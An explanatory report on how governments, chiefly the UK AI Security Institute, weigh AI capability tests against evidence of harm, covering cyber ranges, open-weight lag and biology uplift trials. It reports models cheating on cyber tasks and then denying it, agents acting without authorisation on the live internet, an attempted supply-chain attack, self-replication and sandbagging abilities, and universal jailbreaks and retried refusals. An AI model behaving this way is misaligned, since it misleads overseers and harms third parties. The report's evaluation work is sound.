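# How governments weigh what AI can do against the harm it may cause

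## Two questions a government asks about an AI system

Governments evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide how far to trust them and when to step in. Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and similar systems. These can write text, produce software and operate a computer, while older systems did one fixed job. The most capable general-purpose systems at any given time are called frontier models. Governments base their decisions on two kinds of inquiry. Capability evaluation tests what a system can do, usually with tasks of known difficulty. Harm identification investigates which harms a system could cause or has caused, to whom, and how.

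The same distinction applies to cars. An engineer who drives a new car round a track and records a top speed of 240 km/h has evaluated a capability. A road-safety officer who finds from hospital records that drivers keep hitting children at one crossing, because a hedge hides the children from view, has identified a harm. Measuring the car's top speed would not reveal the danger at the crossing, and the hospital records don't show how fast next year's car will go, which matters if the town is about to allow that car on the same road.

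Tests of an AI system's abilities, too, can suggest harm that may not occur and miss harm that does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Both attackers and the people who repair software want this ability, and the report leaves open which side will gain more. In a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite a harm that no such score would have revealed. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit fakes within the past year. The statement attributes the growth of such abuse to video tools that became widely accessible and to companies with weak safeguards.

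### From an ability to a harm

Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Capability tests measure neither, so *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that test results cannot express risk on their own. Several things have to happen before an ability leads to a harm, such as an attack that locks a hospital's records until the hospital pays a ransom.

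1. Ability. A model can find a flaw in the hospital's software and write the code to exploit it.
2. An actor or system that would use the ability. A criminal group wants the ransom. In a different kind of case the model itself, running as an agent, breaks into a network that nobody told it to enter.
3. Opportunity. The group can get hold of the model and afford to run it, and the hospital has not yet repaired the flaw.
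4. Safeguards. The model may refuse the request, a filter may block the answer, or the company may notice the account and close it. If these measures fail, the attack goes ahead.
5. Harm. The hospital loses its records. Whether that means a bad afternoon or cancelled operations for a month depends on its backups and its staff.

A threat model is a written account of such a chain for a given actor and harm. Writers divide the chain in different ways. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) uses four dimensions: the enabling capability, the threat source, the deployment environment and the resilience of society. On its account, a model becomes too dangerous when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model can therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and patches its software quickly, but unacceptable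 in one that does neither.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year and 1% of them succeed, which makes 10 successes. A new model comes out, and with its help the success rate rises to 3%. If the model has no safeguards, there are now 30 successes a year, 20 more than before. If its safeguards stop 80% of the help, only a fifth of the two-point rise remains. The rate is then 1.4% and the model adds 4 successes. In general,

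added successes = N × u × (1 − s)

where N is the number of attempts, u is the rise in the success rate that the unguarded model would bring, and s is the share of that help which the safeguards stop.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 20 |
| Safeguards stop 80% of the help | 1,000 | 1.4% | 14 | 4 |
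| Same safeguards, attempts double | 2,000 | 1.4% | 28 | 18 |

The second and third rows have the same capability, but the danger differs fivefold. The last row drops the assumption that N stays constant. If the model makes attacks cheap enough to double the number of attempts, the guarded model leads to almost as many extra successful attacks as the unguarded one did. A capability test provides evidence about u, but it doesn't directly measure how many criminals there are or how well the safeguards hold.

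Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models to estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. The researchers first estimated every factor for a world with little or no AI. For one of the nine kinds of attack, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if an AI model reached a given score on two standard hacking tests. The experts answered, discussed their differences and answered again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale.

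In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it, and no single factor accounted for the rise. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far answers can differ. But it also means that the least certain estimates are for the parts of the chain furthest from what capability tests measure. Murray and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

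### What testers measure, and how hard they try

A model's test score depends partly on how hard evaluators try to draw out its best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes writing better prompts and giving the model useful tools and more computing power. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than its later users will have, in which case the score understates what the model can do. A low score on a weak test is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability (one that would let the system or its user cause serious harm).

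Ability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect that its model GPT-4o had become excessively flattering. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The problem was how readily the model agreed with people, which takes no unusual skill, so a harder set of programming problems would not have revealed it.

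When the concern is that people will misuse a model, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available. In the invented example, uplift is the increase from 1% to 3%. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline of existing tools as well as on the model. If a search engine and a free older model would already have taken the attacker to 2.8%, the new release adds very little. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning but note that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines.

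Open-weight models complicate this calculation. Their parameters, the numbers set in training that determine a model's answers, are public, so anyone can download, run and change the models. The developer cannot monitor how such a model is used or recall it. Filters and account checks on the developer's own service no longer apply, which leaves only the model's trained refusals, and a small number of harmful training examples can undo those. In the invented example, s falls towards zero and the 4 added successes rise back towards 20. Once one skilled team has removed the safeguards and published the result, everyone else can use it.

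Tse and colleagues conclude that testers should judge an open-weight model by the worst that a capable actor could make of it, and that concern should start at a lower level of ability than for a closed model. Their conclusion deserves some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. They also give two reasons for less concern. The largest models need so much computing power that most of the danger from altering them comes from well-resourced actors, and defenders benefit from being able to run a strong model on their own machines.

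A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a government or company has said it will act. Older industries state theirs as risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI companies mostly set their thresholds in terms of capabilities. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework gives no probability for that harm, which the assessment counts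 as a defect.

The argument for thresholds based on risk is that they are set in terms of what society cares about and make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting a danger. But nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, so a company under pressure could produce a conveniently low figure. Capability is often put first because people can measure it. Koessler and colleagues propose that someone, ideally a regulator, should decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then work out which abilities would push the risk past that point, and day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on capability tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a similar order, from threat model to threshold to test, provided that elicitation is good enough. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends using capability as a stand-in for risk in cybersecurity, because a full assessment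 would also need to include the cost of adopting the tool, the resources of attackers and defenders, and the size of the possible damage.

### What a national strategy decides

Before acting, a government has to decide which harms count, and that choice determines what testers look for and can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. A government that makes the same choice will learn much more about hacking than about unfair loan decisions.

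A government must also choose who tests a system. Developers know their models best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside testers are freer to report one, but they depend on access, and the terms of that access must also be decided. They may see a model before release or only afterwards, with its safeguards on or off, and through a chat window or with direct access to its weights. Public access can also come in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

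Ziosi and colleagues complain that developers report safety tests in too little detail for others to compare models. But a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could show others how to use the model for the same purpose.

A government also has to decide how to respond to a bad result. It can speak privately with the developer, demand stronger safeguards, or impose a ban. Most risk management in the field is still voluntary, though some jurisdictions, including the European Union, have begun to write parts of it into law. Timing makes the choice of response hard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Capability tests allow earlier action because they can give indirect warning before anyone is hurt, while records of actual harm give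 direct evidence but only after the harm has occurred.

### Why governments took this up in 2023

When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the speed of progress surprised ministers as much as anyone. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The paper gave practical reasons for the state to do its own testing. The companies that built the most advanced systems ran most of the evaluations themselves, without a common standard, and no government or other outsider could verify the results. Some tests also required very sensitive national security knowledge that only governments could provide.

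Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the government had published the institute's functions on 2 November, the second day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States founded its own institute that month, inside the standards agency NIST. The British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in October 2026.

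The founding paper addressed each choice a strategy has to make. It listed a broad range of harms: help with weapons and cybercrime, loss of human control over AI systems, psychological harm, biased outputs and damage to democracy. The institute would run its own tests, alone or with partners, and share the findings as it judged appropriate. Companies would supply information voluntarily. A bad result would have no automatic consequence, because the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe. The government also separated testing AI from promoting it. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed with the ministry, according to Markson (2023) in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

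Other governments copied the approach. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 guest essay on the OECD's website, counts 11 jurisdictions with such institutes or similar bodies, including the EU, India and Singapore.

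## United Kingdom: capability tests chosen by the danger they would reveal

AISI starts with a harm that the British government fears and works backwards to an ability it can test. For example, if ministers worry that a criminal could use an AI agent to take over a company's network, AISI's staff work out which skills the attack would require and build tasks that test them. The feared harm determines what AISI tests, but the result still measures what the model can do. Hacking illustrates this method well because AISI has tested for it since 2023 and has described its tests in detail.

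The early tests were simple. Staff questioned chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which human hackers practise by breaking into a program or website to retrieve a short hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says the institute outgrew the public versions of these challenges because they were too limited and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defenders poorly. AISI began to build its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, drawing on its models of how AI could cause harm. It now uses short tasks to measure individual skills, and ranges to test whether a model can combine those skills in an attack.

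### Short tasks at four levels

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had 96 exercises in its suite of "narrow cyber tasks", including finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption, and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI uses a fixed subset of 70 to compare new models with old ones. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown.

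| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per attempt. AISI then averages the success rates. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so a model that failed all eight but solved everything else would still score 89%. The results for each level are therefore more informative than the overall average.

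Scores also depend on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and with the improved set-up it needed only about 13% as many tokens to solve a quarter of the tasks. AISI concedes that its tests may understate what models can do because it does not always make this effort.

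### A whole network to attack

A real cyberattack takes many steps on several computers, and a mistake at one step can end it. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections, to test whether a model can sustain a long attack. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the standard test, a model makes ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI counts the steps it completes, so the score includes partial progress.

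The network has no security staff or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI also gives the model initial access to the network, which a criminal would have to find or buy. A high score is therefore good evidence of danger to small, badly defended organisations that an attacker has already entered, but much weaker evidence of danger to a bank with a security team on duty all night.

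### From Mythos Preview to Zero Energy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, which it did in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

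OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview's results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert-level success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure is more than four points below the one AISI published in April, so GPT-5.5's lead of less than three points is weak evidence that it is the more capable model. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs.

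Neither model could finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. AISI cautioned against taking comfort in this, because Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The caution was sensible, since a newer version of the same model finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten runs, as Shah (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The token limit also matters. In AISI's results for "The Last Ones", as The Decoder describes them, older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early, while the newest improved steeply after the first million tokens.

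AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. In December 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, before counting Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

Undefended ranges were becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a harder one, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero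 Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the range the first time it was used.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
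| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models built or repaired their own tools and tested hypotheses about the network, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

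Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several features of the test that made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI nonetheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes every time has not reached its limit.

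AISI's finding supports OpenAI's earlier rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want fuller access. A test with the safeguards off cannot show how many attacks those measures would stop.

### The time defenders have to prepare

A developer can monitor or withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. Open-weight models reach the same hacking ability months after closed ones, so AISI treats those months as time for defenders to repair their systems, ideally with the help of the stronger closed models.

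AISI measures the gap by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it published results for two Chinese models. On the 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

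Defenders have less time to prepare than these numbers suggest. GLM-5.2 had been available for weeks when AISI published the comparison, so the time to prepare for February's level of ability had already run out. Only defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find flaws in their own systems in advance. Others can still follow the general advice AISI gave with its Mythos results, such as installing security updates promptly, restricting access and keeping logs.

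Low prices may make the problem worse. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers can make more attempts when each one costs less, as in the invented example, and with an open-weight model they may face both lower costs and no safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again.

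The AI Security Institute states several limits to the comparison. Testers made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The ranges provide weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. When a model stalls halfway through a network, testers cannot tell from the number of steps completed whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The results also apply only to hacking.

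The past lag of 4 to 7 months does not predict the next one. It would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that open developers might not match that model's jump in capability as quickly. A joint British and American test in July found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models.

### When the test becomes a source of harm

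A score is meaningful only if the model solved the task in the way the testers intended. In July 2026 AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on its cyber tasks and found it in all five. Most did not admit to it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). If testers miss the cheating, they can credit a model with a skill it never used. They also have reason to record the cheating as well as correct the score, because skill at getting round rules is relevant to the fear that a model will break into systems it should not enter.

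A week later, on 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

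AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most they could do. Such conditions make a capability test more informative, but also more dangerous if an agent acts outside the exercise. AISI kept internet access off throughout the later Zero Energy test.

The incident also turned attention to propensity. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two studies from the following months on supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that others will install. In one study's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The other study examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during the July incident.

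### Dangers other than hacking

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public overview and drew on tests of more than 30 models. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to counter hype and misinformation. Readers cannot use it to compare companies because AISI left out the names of models and developers. AISI also withheld details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse.

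In biology and chemistry, the feared harm is a weapon, so AISI tests models for the knowledge and laboratory skills needed to make one. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models outscored the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts. On questions about failed experiments, they scored almost 90% higher. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

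Loss of control is harder to test because it has never happened on a large scale. AISI breaks it down into abilities that a system would need to escape human oversight. One is self-replication, in which a system obtains money and computing power and then copies itself to new machines. On 11 simplified tasks of this kind, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and worst at staying on the new machines.

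Another such ability is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It threatens the whole method, since a dangerous model could pass as harmless. AISI found that some models could sandbag when instructed to. It also searched over 2,700 records of earlier tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none. But the search relied largely on the reasoning that models write out as they work, so it could have missed sandbagging that left no trace there. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this kind of problem sets frontier AI apart from simpler systems, because a government can overcome a company's secrecy by forcing it to disclose, but disclosure does not help much if the model itself behaves differently under test.

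AISI also tests safeguards, which capability scores do not measure. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. They found one for every system they had tested, but the effort required had grown. For requests about biological misuse, jailbreaking one model took 10 minutes of an expert's time, and jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Protection was much weaker in other areas, and general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A government therefore cannot infer from a model's capability score how safe it is to release.

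The studies of political persuasion show that a model can have a potentially harmful ability without causing that harm in ordinary use. In AISI's experiments, larger models changed people's political views more than smaller ones did, and techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When AISI studied people who used a chatbot to research political issues, they still became better informed, by almost exactly as much as people who searched the internet themselves. AISI notes that other studies have found otherwise. The chatbot users in its study were also looking for information, whereas a campaign could build a chatbot to persuade them.

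To study emotional dependence, AISI examined people's experience instead of a model's skills. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Researchers also read posts in an online community for users of AI companions. During one outage of the service, posting rose to more than 30 times its usual rate, and many users described anxiety or disrupted sleep. People who join such a community are probably more attached to their companions than most users, so the posts show that this harm occurs but not how common it is.

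### Which harms count

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper, 15 months earlier, had listed biased outputs among the harms.

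The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the change would leave a range of harms to people unaddressed. The objection has merit because even a simple system without frontier abilities can be biased, for example by unfairly turning down loan applicants.

When Kyle announced the new name, he said that the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would protect citizens from people who would use AI against them. The government also presented the change as a way to support economic growth. Another argument for the change is that equality law and the data protection regulator already cover unfair decisions, while few bodies outside government can safely test a model's knowledge of weapons. The strength of this argument depends on whether existing regulators have the staff and access to examine AI systems, and the change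 of name did not provide either.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept more of its old remit than its new name suggests, as its work on persuasion and companionship shows. But even where it studies harm to society directly, it limits its research to effects closely tied to advances in capability and leaves aside more diffuse economic and environmental ones.

### Access without authority

The government gave the Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of the AI Security Institute (AISI), £100 million in 2023. In 2025 AISI put its own funding at £66 million a year. By 2024 it had recruited more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertised "priority access to top models" as one of its attractions. AISI also pays for outside research. By February 2026 its programme on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions had raised £27 million with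 partners and chosen 60 projects. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the technology ministry and moved AISI into a new department that serves the prime minister and cabinet.

AISI's access to models depends on agreements with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI let it test models before release, and it has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Testers usually reach a model through the developer's servers, without holding a copy. Some get a version with weaker safeguards than the public one, but they often cannot retrain it, whereas a determined attacker could retrain an open-weight model.

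AISI has no power to block a release, so its influence depends on persuading developers. In one case, its testers found serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, and the developer fixed them before launch. Under the definition of accountability Rost uses, an overseer can see what the overseen party does, demand that it justify itself, and impose consequences. AISI can see a good deal of what developers do, as long as they continue to cooperate, but it cannot impose consequences. A company that disliked a result could release the model anyway, or offer less access next time.

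A law could change this. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but no such law was in force at the start of December 2026. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham had committed the government in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI will help to develop these with industry and does not seek to make requirements mandatory, though the resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards.

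Pressure for something firmer grew in late November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter at a parliamentary hearing on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also told the hearing that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

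Burnham responded mainly by calling for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and he hopes to secure a deal through the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

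## Uplift studies in biology and chemistry: testing whether a model helps a person do harm

AISI found that the best models answer biology questions better than people with doctorates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities, on a test of practical virology problems. Such scores worry governments because an untrained person with bad intentions could consult the same model. But the tests measure how a model performs alone on questions that experts wrote, and a person would still have to make the weapon.

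A novice may not know what to ask a model, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that people learn by practice, such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Uplift studies test the combined effect of these factors by giving a model to some people and ordinary tools to others, then comparing how many in each group complete a task.

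### How researchers design a trial

The participants in an uplift study should resemble the person in the threat model. If the concern is an attack by a lone amateur, researchers recruit novices, but the results then show little about what trained biologists could do with the same model.

Researchers next randomly assign each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick the model, and their success would seem to come from the model. The comparison group has the internet so that researchers don't credit the model with help that a search engine already gives.

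Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers substitute a harmless task that calls for similar skills. They define success before the trial starts, for example as a sample of a given quality within eight weeks, and register the definition publicly so that they cannot switch to a more striking outcome later. Whoever marks the samples should not know which group produced them. The estimate is then simple:

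uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide the success rate of people who use the model by that of the comparison group. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both threefold, but among 1,000 people the first means 20 more successes and the second means 400. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. That warning would be unreliable in a small trial, since a group of 50 can easily have no successes when the true rate is several per cent.

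They also recommend testing the model alone on the same task. Without that result, researchers cannot tell whether people and the model achieved something together or people just copied the model's answers.

### An invented trial with 50 people in each group

Suppose that 100 novices attempt a laboratory task. Of the 50 with only the internet, 10 succeed (20%). Of the 50 who also have a model, 15 succeed (30%). The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but luck alone could produce a gap of that size. A 95% confidence interval shows how much room to leave for luck. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift. With p₁ and p₂ for the success rates with and without the model, and n for the number of people in each group, the usual approximation is

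(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here that gives 0.10 ± 0.17, an interval from −7 to +27 percentage points. The result is consistent with a model that slightly hinders people or one that more than doubles their success. The researchers would correctly report "no significant difference", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the model is harmless.

| People in each group | Success without model | Success with model | Estimated uplift | 95% interval |
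|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 30% | 10 points | −7 to 27 |
| 50 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 to 38 |
| 300 | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 3 to 17 |

If the true rates were 20% and 30%, a trial with groups of 50 would produce an interval entirely above zero only about one time in five. This chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power. Raising it to the usual 80% would take about 290 people in each group. The smaller trial would miss even a true doubling, from 20% to 40%, about four times in ten.

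Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for 95% power in safety trials, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. If a trial finds no significant difference, they also want researchers to test whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. They give a fivefold rise as an example of such an effect, which seems lenient, since a threefold rise was enough to add 20 successful attacks a year in the earlier hypothetical cyberattack example.

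Larger groups only reduce the role of chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a checklist from social science that also covers whether the model caused the difference, whether the task measures the ability in question, and whether the result holds for other people and places. It adds a principle on transparency and repeatability.

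### Small early trials

The first public studies, in 2023 and 2024, mostly had people look up information or write plans. Hands-on laboratory studies were rare, short or limited to ten people, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

Small trials nonetheless influenced decisions. Anthropic tested novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then its Claude 4 models, and found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that this finding contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety class. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and criticised them for having too few participants, no comparison groups, and methods too different to allow comparison of the results.

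### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff told them what to produce but not how to make it.

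The five tasks resembled stages in building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The estimated uplift is −1.4 percentage points, and the formula above gives a rough interval from −9 to +6. The results are compatible with a success rate among people with models of anywhere from a quarter of the comparison group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

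The work proved much harder than expected. The researchers had chosen the trial's size by assuming success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence that models of that time did not make novices competent within eight weeks, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

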